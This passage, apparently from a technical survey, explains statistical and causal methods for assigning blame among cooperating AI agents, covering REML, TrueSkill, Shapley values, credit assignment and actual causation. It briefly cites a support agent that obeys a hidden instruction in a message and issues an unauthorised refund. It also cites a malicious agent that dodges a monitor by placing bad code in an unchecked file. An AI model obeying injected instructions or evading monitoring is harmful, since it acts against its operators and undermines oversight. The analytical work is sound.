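If the outcomes and the random effects all follow bell curves, the calculation over hidden values has an exact formula, so the developer doesn't need sampling. The developer estimates a few variances with the standard method, *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), and then calculates each agent's effect by shrinkage.

REML corrects for ordinary maximum likelihood's tendency to underestimate variance. The additive estimates for A, B and C were 0.11, 0.17 and 0.35. Their average is 0.21, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.0312. Ordinary maximum likelihood would divide this by three, giving a variance of 0.0104. This is too low on average because 0.21 was calculated from the same three estimates, so they are closer to it overall than to the true average. In this simple case, REML corrects for this by dividing by two instead, which gives 0.0156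 before any allowance for noise. With fifty agents, the two methods would differ by only 2%.

The method is fast, but it can find no difference between the agents even when they do differ. Suppose ten agents each work alone 20 times, and their true failure rates have an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Chance alone produces more variation than that. In about 40% of such datasets, the observed rates will vary less than expected from chance alone, and REML will estimate the variance between agents at exactly zero. Shrinkage then gives all ten agents the same estimate. A developer could easily mistake this for evidence that the agents are equally good, when 20 runs each were too few to tell. Rosche points out that Bayesian estimation still gives a range of plausible variances in such cases.

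Success-or-failure outcomes don't follow a bell curve, so software has to approximate the calculation. When each agent has only a few runs, some of the faster approximations underestimate how much agents differ.

### Message passing and TrueSkill

The methods described so far usually fit all the runs together, but a company with a constant stream of results may prefer to update its ratings after each run. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes the system Microsoft adopted to do this on Xbox Live, its online gaming service, where players compete in changing teams but each needs an individual rating.

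TrueSkill stores an estimated skill for each player and the standard deviation of that estimate. In its model, a player's performance in a game is their skill plus luck, a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and the team with the higher total wins. *Message passing* updates the estimates in small steps that follow these relationships. It first computes the expected difference between the teams from the players' skills. After the game, it adjusts that difference to match the result and works backward to update each player's skill estimate and standard deviation.

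Once a team has won, the difference must be positive, which cuts off the part of the bell curve below zero. TrueSkill replaces the truncated curve with a full bell curve that has the same mean and variance, to keep every later step simple. TrueSkill's updates took less than twice as long as those of Elo, the much simpler rating system used in chess.

Within a team, each member's rating changes in proportion to the variance of their current estimate. On the Xbox scale, new players start at 25 with a standard deviation of 8.33. Suppose a new player teams up with an established player, who is also rated 25 but with a standard deviation of 1, and they lose to two new players. The new player's rating falls by 3.3 points and the established player's by only 0.05. This is a reasonable update of beliefs, since much less is known about the new player, but it doesn't show that the new player caused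 98% of the loss.

TrueSkill also loses the correlations between its estimates, because it stores each player's skill separately after every game. If two new players always play together, their results give information only about the sum of their skills, so neither player's standard deviation should ever fall below about 5.9. TrueSkill's standard deviations keep falling well below that, so it overstates how precisely the data determine each player's rating. A developer who used it for AI agents would have to check the rosters for such pairs.

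The Xbox leaderboards rank players by their estimated skill minus three standard deviations, so a new player starts at zero. This keeps lucky newcomers off the top of the list. Ranking agents this way would put untested agents at the bottom, alongside agents that had failed many times.

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of test games of Halo 2. TrueSkill predicted results slightly better in three of the four types of game. For teams of eight, it put 38.2% of teams in the wrong order, against 39.5% for Elo. For teams of four, it did slightly worse, at 35.2% against 34.9%. It also failed to identify evenly matched games between these small teams, possibly because most of those games were capture-the-flag, where a team's performance may not be the sum of its players' performances.

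Later evidence supports this suspicion about the model. *A New Bayesian Rating System for Team Competitions* (Nikolenko and Sirotkin, 2011) applied TrueSkill to 680 quiz-like tournaments in which about 50,000 players often changed teams, predicting each tournament from the earlier ones. Over the last 300 tournaments, TrueSkill put 39.5% of pairs of teams in the wrong order. Averaging the members' performances instead of summing them reduced this to 32.6%, because summing gives too much credit to members of small teams that win. Handling large ties better reduced it to 22.9% even with the sum, and a specially tuned rule for combining performances reduced it to 21.2%. Ties would be common in tests of AI agents too, since all teams that pass a task share the same result.

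*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) uses TrueSkill to rate system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. It keeps the default settings, which match those Herbrich and colleagues chose for Xbox players. Each prompt competes alone, so this use doesn't test how well TrueSkill divides credit within a team.

### Errors that a good fit can hide

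In models with hidden types, an algorithm that has converged can still give misleading results because the type labels are interchangeable. Calling careful agents "type 1" and careless agents "type 2" gives the same likelihood as the reverse, and four types have 24 equivalent labellings. Suppose careful agents succeed in 90% of runs and careless ones in 50%. If two MCMC chains use opposite labels, averaging the chains gives both types a success rate of 70%. The developer can avoid this by ordering the types by success rate in every draw, or by reporting only quantities that don't depend on the labels, such as the predicted failure rate of a particular pair of agents.

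The likelihood for these models can also have several peaks that are not just relabellings of each other. An algorithm that only increases the likelihood at each step will stop at whichever peak is nearest. The usual precaution is to run it from many different starting values, keep the best fit and check whether the other fits lead to the same decisions.

Agents that have never failed cause a different problem. Suppose agent D has taken part in 20 runs, all successful. EM estimates its error rate at exactly zero, and the usual formula also gives a standard error of zero. But an agent that errs in 14% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without an error. The zero estimate also causes a problem when new data are added and EM is restarted from the old estimates. The expectation step multiplies D's expected errors by its current rate of zero, so D receives no blame for later failures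 while its teammates have positive rates. A prior that rules out a rate of exactly zero solves both problems.

The prior can determine the ranking when some agents have few runs. In the earlier comparison of a new and a familiar coder, the familiar coder ranked slightly worse under a prior with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between coders. With 20 points and the same run records, the new coder would rank worse, because the estimated failure rates would be 54% for the new coder and 45% for the familiar one. If the ranking reverses under another reasonable prior, the developer needs more runs of the new coder.

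The estimate of sorting also depends on assumptions about how teams form. Bonhomme's main nonlinear model started from the assumption that authors' types were unrelated to who worked with whom, which pulls the estimate toward zero. When he modelled team formation too, the share of variance due to sorting in two-author articles rose from 10% to 19%. A developer who assigns agents to teams at random can safely assume that agents' types are unrelated to their teams.

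### A routine for checking the results

The most useful check is to test whether the method gives the right answer on simulated data, where the developer already knows it. The developer keeps the real rosters and number of runs, chooses a contribution for each agent, and simulates outcomes from the model. They then fit the model to these outcomes as if the contributions were unknown, and repeat this several hundred times.

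If A, B and C have true error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and each pair has 100 runs, C would rank worst in more than 99% of simulations, but A would rank best in only about 80%. With the earlier lopsided rosters, where 280 of the 300 runs paired A with B, C would rank worst in only about 80%. Simulating on the real rosters reveals this drop, which a textbook result that assumes balanced data would not show.

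Some of the simulations should deliberately break the model's assumptions. For example, the developer could make a tenth of the simulated tasks impossible, as with the leak described earlier, then fit a model without a leak and measure how much of the blame it assigns to the agents. Data simulated from the fitted model can't reveal this error, because it includes no impossible tasks.

The developer should then test predictions on real teams that the model hasn't seen, holding out whole rosters. If runs of A and B appear in both the fitting data and the test data, the model can predict them well by matching that pair's average, even if it divides the blame between A and B wrongly. Predicting a new combination depends much more on getting the individual contributions right. The test should score the predicted probabilities rather than the share of correct predictions, because if teams fail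 in 30% of runs, a model that always predicts success will be right 70% of the time.

Rosche's *bml* software can help with part of this. It has tools for comparing chains, listing the priors, simulating outcomes from the fitted model and estimating how well the model would predict each run if that run were left out. Leaving out one run at a time is a less demanding test than leaving out a whole roster, so the developer would still need to run the roster test separately.

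Overall fit scores deserve some caution. Rosche reports a score that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity, so lower is better. The model that ignored shared parties scored 3844, while his two multiple-membership models scored 3878 and 3869. He still preferred the multiple-membership models because his simulations showed that ignoring shared parties makes estimates look too certain. His choice seems right for someone who wants to know about the parties, though the score doesn't support the extra complexity.

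Another test is to split each roster's runs in half, fit the model to each half and compare the rankings. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses a similar check on credit estimates that come from re-running a team. For a chain of two agents, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.64, where 1 would be complete agreement. Each ranking used only half the data, so a ranking based on all the runs should be somewhat more reliable than this figure suggests.

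The final report should give the uncertainty in the ranks as well as in the rates. A plain ranking of A, B and C would not show that C's place is much more certain than the order of A and B.

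## Dividing a failure among agents by rule

Even a developer who knows the error rates of A, B and C has to decide how to count the failures in which more than one of them erred. In the noisy-OR model, A erred in 18% of the full team's failures, B in 35% and C in 70%, which adds up to 123%. If a different company owns each agent and the three companies have to split the cost of refunding customers, their shares must add up to 100%. One solution is to agree on conditions for a fair division and then use a rule that meets them.

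### The Shapley value

The best-known rule is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. An agent's share of the failure is the average rise in the failure rate when it joins the team, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time. The average is needed because the rise depends on which agents have already joined.

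Something has to do each agent's job until it joins. Suppose that an error-free stand-in does it, so that a team made up only of stand-ins never fails. With error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the six orders give these charges:

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.288 |
| A, C, B | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.360 |
| B, A, C | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.288 |
| B, C, A | 0.048 | 0.200 | 0.320 |
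| C, A, B | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.400 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.120 | 0.400 |
| Average | 0.073 | 0.153 | 0.343 |

In the last order, for example, the failure rate rises from 0 to 0.4 when C joins, to 0.52 when B joins and to 0.568 when A joins, so A's charge is 0.048. Apart from rounding, the averages add up to 0.568, the failure rate of the full team. A's share of all failures is 13%, B's is 27% and C's is 60%.

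The general formula for agent i in a team of n is:

φᵢ = sum over all S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is any subset of the other agents, including the empty set, and |S| is its size. The term v(S) is the failure rate when the agents in S do their own jobs and stand-ins do the rest. The factor in the first brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the agents in S join before i.

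*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) lists the four properties, or axioms, that justify the rule. No other rule has all four:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole amount to be divided, which is the team's failure rate minus the failure rate of a team of stand-ins.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that would change the failure rate equally in every team get equal shares.
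- **Dummy:** an agent that never changes the failure rate gets a share of zero.
- **Additivity:** dividing two sets of failures separately and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing them together.

Because the rule is additive, the developer can also calculate the shares one run at a time, splitting the blame for each failed run equally among the agents that made a fatal error. Agent A errs alone in 4.8% of runs, with one other agent in 4.4%, and with both others in 0.8%. Its share is therefore 0.048 + 0.044/2 + 0.008/3, which again gives 0.073.

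A simpler rule, *leave-one-out*, replaces one agent at a time in the full team and assigns that agent the resulting change in the failure rate. This gives 0.048 for A, 0.108 for B and 0.288 for C, a total of 0.444. The missing 0.124 is the rate of runs in which at least two agents erred, where replacing one of them would not have helped. If the team fails only when all three agents err, leave-one-out assigns too much blame, because each agent gets the whole failure rate of 0.8%, for a total of 2.4%. The Shapley value assigns each agent a third of 0.8%, even though C errs four times as often as A, because the failure needs all three errors.

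The axioms don't account for the agents' duties. In the earlier example of the invented fact, the research agent and the verifier that missed it each get half the blame. Someone who thinks the verifier's whole purpose was to catch errors may find this unfair. Weighted versions of the rule can give the verifier a larger share, but the parties then have to agree on the weights.

### Choosing the stand-in

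The shares also depend on what the developer compares each agent with. If the stand-ins make fatal errors too, the same three agents get different shares:

| Stand-in's error rate | A | B | C | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.073 | 0.153 | 0.343 | 0.568 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.068 | 0.230 | 0.297 |
| 20% | −0.056 | 0 | 0.136 | 0.080 |

If the stand-in errs in 20% of runs, A's share is negative because the team fails less often with A than with the stand-in. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes a similar division of a team's score, in which an agent that lowers performance gets a negative share. In both cases, the sign shows only how the agent compares with its stand-in.

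Perfect stand-ins exist only in theory, so developers who test real systems need other methods. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared four: removing the agent, asking a language model to predict the effect of removing it, running the agent on a different language model, and giving it an improved prompt. In a Minecraft planning test with an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to the others), removal concentrated the scores on a few agents, because the system can hardly work without its orchestrator. Switching language models spread the scores much more evenly. The predictions took little compute but were unreliable. On individual tasks, they differed from the actual result of removing agents in 30–52% of cases, mostly by predicting success when the team failed.

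It therefore makes sense to choose the stand-in that matches the planned repair, since an agent can be indispensable and still have little room for improvement. Lu and colleagues picked one agent per system and improved its prompt. Averaged over their tests, teams succeeded 44.2% of the time when the agent was chosen using Shapley values based on removal, and 49.1% when the values were based on the improved prompts.

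How a rule divides a failure also depends on which outcome is measured. In a medical team that Lu and colleagues audited, changing the specialist agent's language model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the team's score for ethical reasoning by 0.06, more than changing any other agent's model did.

### Estimating shares without testing every subset

An exact calculation requires the failure rate of every subset of agents, and each rate takes many runs to estimate. Three agents have eight subsets, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million.

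Developers can instead draw some orders at random, add the agents in each order and average each agent's charges. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which divides a failure among the steps of one run, also pairs each random order with its reverse. In the example, A's charge ranges from 0.048 to 0.1 in single orders, but only from 0.070 to 0.074 when averaged over such a pair. With 100 random orders and one run of each team, however, the standard error of A's share would be about 0.058, nearly as large as the share itself. Almost all of that error would come from chance in the runs, so pairing the orders would barely reduce it.

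The structure of a system can reduce the computation required. In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided the performance of a stock-trading team among three analysts, three agents that turned the analysts' reports into market outlooks, and a trader. Their method skips subsets of agents that can't produce a trade, such as any without the trader. It also reuses intermediate outputs, since an analyst's report doesn't depend on which other analysts are present. They report that the method cut calls to the language model by more than 80%.

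Leave-one-out takes even less computation, and Lu and colleagues found that it usually ranks agents much as the Shapley value does. The average rank correlation was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on the type of stand-in, and leave-one-out used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). It did poorly on an office-work benchmark where two agents had the same role. Removing either one made little difference while the other remained, so leave-one-out gave most agents scores near zero, and the correlation with Shapley values fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Leave-one-out can help a developer find an agent that the team can't do without, but it is less reliable when agents can do each other's work.

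### How reinforcement learning divides a team reward

Reinforcement learning trains agents by rewarding good results. When a team shares one reward, training requires a way to work out which agents' actions contributed to it. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*, and developed several solutions before language-model agents existed.

*Difference rewards*, which Wolpert and Tumer described in 2001, compare the team's actual reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a fixed default action:

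agent's reward = G(actual actions) − G(actual actions, with this agent's replaced by the default)

G is the team's reward. The difference is leave-one-out applied to a single situation, and it has the same weakness. If B and C both make fatal errors, correcting either one alone does not change G, so both get a difference of zero.

*Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients*, or COMA, by Foerster and colleagues (2018), replaces the default action with the agent's own habits:

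credit = Q(chosen action) − sum of [probability of each possible action × Q(that action)]

Q is the expected team reward for an action, with the other agents' actions held fixed. A separate model, the *critic*, learns to predict Q. Suppose a verifier approves 80% of drafts, and the team succeeds 50% of the time when the verifier approves and 75% when it demands a revision. The average Q is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. Subtracting this average from each action's Q gives −0.05 for approving and 0.20 for demanding a revision.

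*Value decomposition* learns a value for each agent's actions from the team reward alone. In value-decomposition networks (VDN, 2017), these values add up to the team's value. QMIX (2018) combines them with a more flexible function whose output never falls when one agent's value rises. In both methods, if each agent chooses its highest-valued action, the resulting combination has the highest estimated value for the team.

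These methods all aim to improve the agents' choices, and credit can do that without measuring what each agent contributed. In the COMA example, a verifier that approves every draft has an average of 0.50 and gets zero credit for approving, although approving every draft lowers the team's success rate by 25 percentage points. This is harmless in training, where the agent needs to learn which actions are better than its usual ones, but a consistently bad agent would escape blame if the same credit were used to attribute failures.

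The hidden values in VDN are also not uniquely determined. Adding 0.2 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 0.2 from all of another's leaves the team's value and every agent's best action unchanged, as with the planners and coders earlier. QMIX allows even more freedom because it can scale up one agent's values and scale them back down when it combines them. Neither method can represent some kinds of teamwork. For example, if two coders succeed only when they choose the same file format, the better format for one depends on the other's choice, so no fixed ranking of either coder's options is right.

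### Where these methods stand now

VDN, QMIX and COMA assume that each agent chooses from a short list of actions. A language-model agent's action can be a whole message, and nobody can list every possible message. *The Trace Is the State* and the paper by Xia and colleagues discuss value decomposition as earlier work but use other methods.

Difference rewards are still in use. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains two agents, one that thinks about a problem and one that solves it. The thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the solver gets alone.

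SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), credits each worker with a leave-one-out difference, although the paper describes the method as based on the Shapley value. SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, modestly above the best rival's 30.81, and the credit was only one of three parts of the reward. SHARP's formula would also be poor at assigning blame. A planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. In a failed run no worker can have positive credit, so the planner's credit is always zero, even if its plan caused the failure.

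C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State*, keeps COMA's comparison with an agent's usual behaviour but replaces the critic's predictions with actual runs. It goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, keeps everything before it fixed, and has the same agent write several alternatives. The rest of the team then finishes the task several times from each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average for the other alternatives. For example, if four messages lead to success in 100%, 75%, 75% and 25% of continuations, the last message's credit is 0.25 − 0.83, or about −0.58.

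C3 worked well on a two-agent team that solved mathematics problems. With four continuations per message, its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference that used 16. Two such references correlated with each other at only 0.73, so C3 had little room to improve. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29. When C3 supplied the credit for training, the pair solved 82.8% of problems on one benchmark, compared with 74.5% for the better of two other training methods.

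The ranking was much less reliable in longer chains. In the split-half check described earlier, the correlation for the opening message fell from 0.64 with two agents to 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The first of the ten agents only restated the problem, so its alternative messages hardly affected the result. C3 also needs a trace that records everything the later agents relied on, and it requires more computation as the number of messages grows. The May 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no other method in its collection that estimated credit for single messages by intervening on them.

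*The Trace Is the State* also explains why removing an agent measures the value of having it there at all, not the value of one message. Later agents that receive an empty message face a situation that may never arise in normal use, and more runs don't correct for this. But C3, like COMA, gives a credit of about zero to an agent that makes the same mistake in every alternative, so it is better suited to finding an unusually bad message than to deciding which agent to replace.

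### Using shares to diagnose failures

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, combine the Shapley value with causal inference to find the agent responsible for a failed run. They first work out from the trace which agents used which outputs, and trace the failure back along those links. They then score each agent:

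score = Shapley value × (simulated result if the agent had performed normally − actual result)

The score counts only if the simulated result is good enough to pass as a success. Multiplying the two parts picks out agents that are both important and worth correcting. However, the scores no longer add up to the failure, so they don't divide it in Shapley's sense.

Ma and colleagues split the 184 failures that Zhang and colleagues had collected into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The table compares the method with a language model that reads the whole trace at once.

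| Share of failures with the right agent named | Automatically generated teams | Hand-built teams |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 48.5% | 56.8% |
| Reading the whole trace | 54.3% | 55.2% |

In the paper's own figures, reading the trace named the right agent more often than the method did for the automatically generated teams, although the paper claims to beat every rival on every measure. The method's lead in naming the agent for the hand-built teams is too small to mean much. The method was clearly better at finding the faulty step, at 36.2% against 25.5% for the best rival on the automatically generated teams and 18.2% against 7.0% on the hand-built teams. Leaving out the Shapley value lowered accuracy on the automatically generated teams by 6.4 points for agents and 11.7 for steps, so the Shapley value seems to help.

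In a separate test on 50 failed runs, repairs based on the method's diagnoses raised the success rate from 15.4% to 37.8%, while random repairs raised it only to 18.3%. This is good evidence that the diagnoses were useful. None of these tests shows that the shares were right, because the human labels identify only one agent per failure, not each agent's share.

Jiang and colleagues use a language model to trace each scored point in the final answer back to the agents whose work it relied on, without running any subsets. Suppose one agent finds a piece of evidence, a second rewrites it, and a third writes the answer directly from the original. The first and third agents each get half the credit, and the second gets none because the answer didn't use its version.

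Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents working independently, and compared its rankings with exact Shapley values. Kendall's rank correlation (where 1 is complete agreement) was 0.81, against 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.48 for a language model that judged the contributions directly. The method needed about 14 model calls per question instead of 96. This was a favourable test because the team was designed so that the agents' work didn't interact. In four more complex workflows, they found agents that contributed little to the answer but could still make the whole system collapse when someone corrupted their output, so a small share of the credit for successes doesn't show that an agent is harmless.

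### Whether a fair share is a causal finding

One objection to all such rules is that fairness is different from causation. The axioms describe how people might want to share a total, and no experiment could show that the symmetry axiom is true. A developer who sees 60% of a failure assigned to agent C may mistake a convention for a discovery about the system.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it summarises many causal comparisons. Every charge in the table of orders is the difference between two teams' failure rates, which a developer can measure by running both teams. *Causal Agent Replay* shows why averaging these differences helps. Suppose a run fails only if two errors both occur, and both do. Correcting either error alone saves the run, so each seems fully responsible and their effects add up to 2. But once one error has been corrected, correcting the other changes nothing,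 so each also seems irrelevant. The Shapley value averages the two comparisons and gives each error 0.5.

The reply is right about what goes into the average, but the average can hide whether a developer has to correct one error or both. Suppose instead that either error alone would have made the run fail, and both occurred. The shares are again 0.5 each, but the developer now has to correct both errors, whereas correcting one was enough in the first case. The results for the separate subsets show this difference, so it is worth reporting them alongside the shares.

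The reply also assumes that somebody ran the subsets. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks evidence about contributions by its causal strength, with indirect signals of progress at the bottom, records of which information an agent used in the middle, and interventions followed by new runs at the top. By that standard, the shares that Jiang and colleagues calculate from one trace belong in the middle. The shares of 13%, 27% and 60% for A, B and C come from a model fitted to pairs, so they depend on its assumption that the agents err independently.

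Even accurate shares describe the team's failures only on average. If a trace shows that C made no fatal error in a particular run, C's 60% share is no evidence that it caused that failure. Three companies that had agreed to split every refund in those proportions could still charge C's owner under their contract, but the charge would not show that C caused the failure.

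## Changing one agent's action and running again

*Causal Agent Replay* argues that finding the cause of a particular failure takes an intervention, which means changing an action and running the agent again. Its example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out the agent's earlier decision, though someone reading the trace might blame that step. If the agent repeated the step, it would almost certainly issue the refund again.

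### A causal model of one run

A *structural causal model* has one equation for each event, which gives the event as a function of earlier events and chance. If agents A, B and C act in turn, the model of a run is:

- A's action = f₁(task, U₁)
- B's action = f₂(task, A's action, U₂)
- C's action = f₃(task, A's action, B's action, U₃)
- outcome = f₄(all three actions)

Each U represents the randomness affecting one agent, such as the randomness in a language model's output. Together, the task and the values of U determine the run. To find what would have happened if B had acted differently, the developer replaces B's equation with the new action, keeps every U the same and solves the other equations again. A's action stays the same because it came before B's, but C may respond to B's new action.

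Under the *but-for test*, which lawyers also use, an action caused the failure if the failure would not have happened without it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' test for a decisive error is a version of this.

The but-for test can miss the causes of *overdetermined* failures, which have more than one sufficient cause. If B and C both make fatal errors in the same run, correcting only one of them doesn't prevent the failure, so the test identifies neither agent as a cause. About 22% of the full team's failures in the noisy-OR model are overdetermined.

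One solution is to let a cause consist of several actions, as long as all of them are needed. The errors of B and C together then pass the test. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that this can still give strange results. In one of its examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water is not already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, the assassin would have used the second chance and the victim would still have died. Under the but-for test, the cause of death is therefore poisoning the water the first time *and not poisoning it the second time*.

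### Actual causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation* to deal with such cases. In Halpern's revised version of 2015, a set of actions caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The actions and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would have been different if those actions had been different and certain other actions (possibly none) had stayed as they actually were.
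3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

For the assassin, we can hold the second chance fixed as it actually happened, with no poison added. Changing the first action then saves the victim, so the first poisoning was the cause. For B and C, holding one agent's action fixed keeps its fatal error, so the cause is still both errors together.

This tells the developer that both agents took part in causing the failure but not how much each one mattered. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and blame*, proposed a measure for that, the *degree of responsibility*:

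degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make this action decisive. If a candidate wins a vote by 6–5, changing any one of the six winning votes would change the result, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before one voter's choice mattered, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

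The table compares this measure with the Shapley value for a failed run.

| What went wrong | Degree of responsibility of each agent that erred | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|
| One agent erred, and one error was enough | 1 | 1 |
| Two agents erred, and either error was enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two agents erred, and the failure needed both errors | 1 | 1/2 |

Unlike the Shapley value, the degree of responsibility distinguishes the last two rows. A degree of 1 means that correcting that agent's error alone would have made the run succeed. But the degrees needn't add up to 1, so they aren't useful for splitting a bill among the agents.

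The measure also assumes that the developer knows what each agent did. For cases where the developer doesn't, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, the expected degree of responsibility given what someone knows. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if nobody knows who has the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A developer who knows only that the group of A, B and C failed, and trusts the noisy-OR model, would assign degrees of blame of 0.13 to A, 0.27 to B and 0.60 to C. These match the Shapley shares because, when one error is enough to cause failure, both rules divide responsibility for each failed run equally among the agents that erred. If the developer then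 reads the trace and finds that only B erred, B's degree of blame becomes 1 and the others' become 0.

Neither measure captures everything people mean by blame. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) points out that both leave out what the agent intended and how good or bad the outcomes were.

### When agents respond to one another

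Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic found a further problem in teams whose members watch each other. In another of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Halpern's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause because, if the poison is held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the result. An AI equivalent would be a monitor that checks one file while a malicious agent sees which file it checks and puts the bad code in another.

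Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore look at what each agent knew when it acted. They start with a set of actions that passes the but-for test and check whether each agent would have had the same information in the changed run. Actions for which the information would have been the same count as the cause, and the rest are only background conditions. Under this definition, only the assassin is to blame, not the bodyguard. In the example with two chances to poison the water, the first poisoning is the cause.

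They also found that an agent can sometimes reduce its degree of responsibility by being more determined to do harm. An assassin who would not have used the second chance has a degree of 1 for the death, but one who would have used it has only 1/2, because saving the victim would have meant changing two actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting an agent's own backup actions in its favour, which gives both assassins a degree of 1.

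The researchers tested the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes, with 50 games for each of five deck sizes. With six cards per player, the two agents took 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, Halpern's definition counted two or more of the 12 actions as causes even though the agent would have had different information in the changed run, and the but-for test counted three or more. Correcting this and the bodyguard problem changed the agents' degrees of responsibility in any one game by at most 50–112% in total, depending on how the researchers combined the causes, so a typical change would be smaller.

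It can be hard to name one cause of a failure. Triantafyllou and colleagues studied a five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw and found 19 combinations of causes and conditions under which their agents would have won. As they took more details of these combinations into account, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other. The game was simple, and they knew the rules each player followed and the exact role of chance, which is more than most developers know about a language model. Their search was also exhaustive, which would take too long for larger problems. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaces it with a tree search that uses random sampling.

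### Blame that rewards worse behaviour

In an earlier paper, *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), the same three researchers study how to divide a team's average shortfall, the gap between its expected results and the best it could achieve. They compare each agent's choice with the best one it could have made, and show that the Shapley value can then assign an agent more blame for making a better choice.

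In an invented example, coder B always uses file format Y. The team succeeds in 50% of runs if coder A uses format X and in 60% if A uses format Z. If both coders used X, the team would succeed in every run, but if A uses Z, the team can't succeed in more than 60% of runs, whatever B does.

| A's format | Success rate | Shortfall | A's Shapley share | B's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 50 points | 5 points | 45 points |
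| Z | 60% | 40 points | 20 points | 20 points |

Switching A from X to Z improves the team's results. It also quadruples A's blame, because B could have rescued the team with A on X but not with A on Z. If a company paid A's developer according to these shares of blame, the developer would have a reason to keep A on X.

A leave-one-out rule, which blames each agent only for the improvement it could have made alone, avoids this, but the blame needn't add up to the shortfall. The researchers propose a method that keeps the right incentives by assigning less blame in total. They also suggest that uncertainty about how an agent behaves should never increase its blame. They name this rule after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish an innocent one. In their simulations, methods that assigned more blame were usually more sensitive to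 such uncertainty.

### Letting the agent choose again

These definitions say what a cause is, but a developer with a failed run still needs a way to find one. *Causal Agent Replay* describes software that does this for a single agent's run:

1. It records what the agent saw before each step, what the agent did and what its tools returned.
2. It goes back to one step, keeps everything before it the same and has the same language model choose an action again.
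3. It lets the agent finish the task from there, repeats this many times and measures how often the result is still bad.
4. It does the same for every other step, then selects the latest step at which choosing again still makes a difference too large to put down to chance.

The rule takes the latest step because going back to an early one also gives the agent another chance at every later one. Suppose a task has three steps and only the second matters, because the agent makes a bad decision there 30% of the time. In a failed run, choosing again from step 1 or step 2 reduces the failure rate from 100% to 30%, while choosing again from step 3 leaves it at 100%. The effect is the same size for the first two steps, but the rule correctly selects step 2 because it is later. *Causal Agent Replay* calls the selected step the point of commitment.

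The rule would also work for a team, and the agent it selects would depend on how the errors combine. If B and C act in that order and both make fatal errors, the rule selects B. Rerunning from C's step can't help because B has already ruined the run. Rerunning from B's step lets both agents choose again, and both avoid an error 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6). In the earlier example of the invented fact, the rule selects the verifier, as Chen and colleagues do, provided the verifier sometimes catches such errors.

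The software can also calculate Shapley values for the steps, for failures that need more than one error. The paper tests this on an artificial model in which two particular steps each go wrong 30% of the time and the result is bad only if both do. The effects of choosing again at these steps would be 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, but choosing again at every step could achieve at most 0.91. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct value of 0.455 each. In another artificial model, with three steps, the software found the one that mattered.

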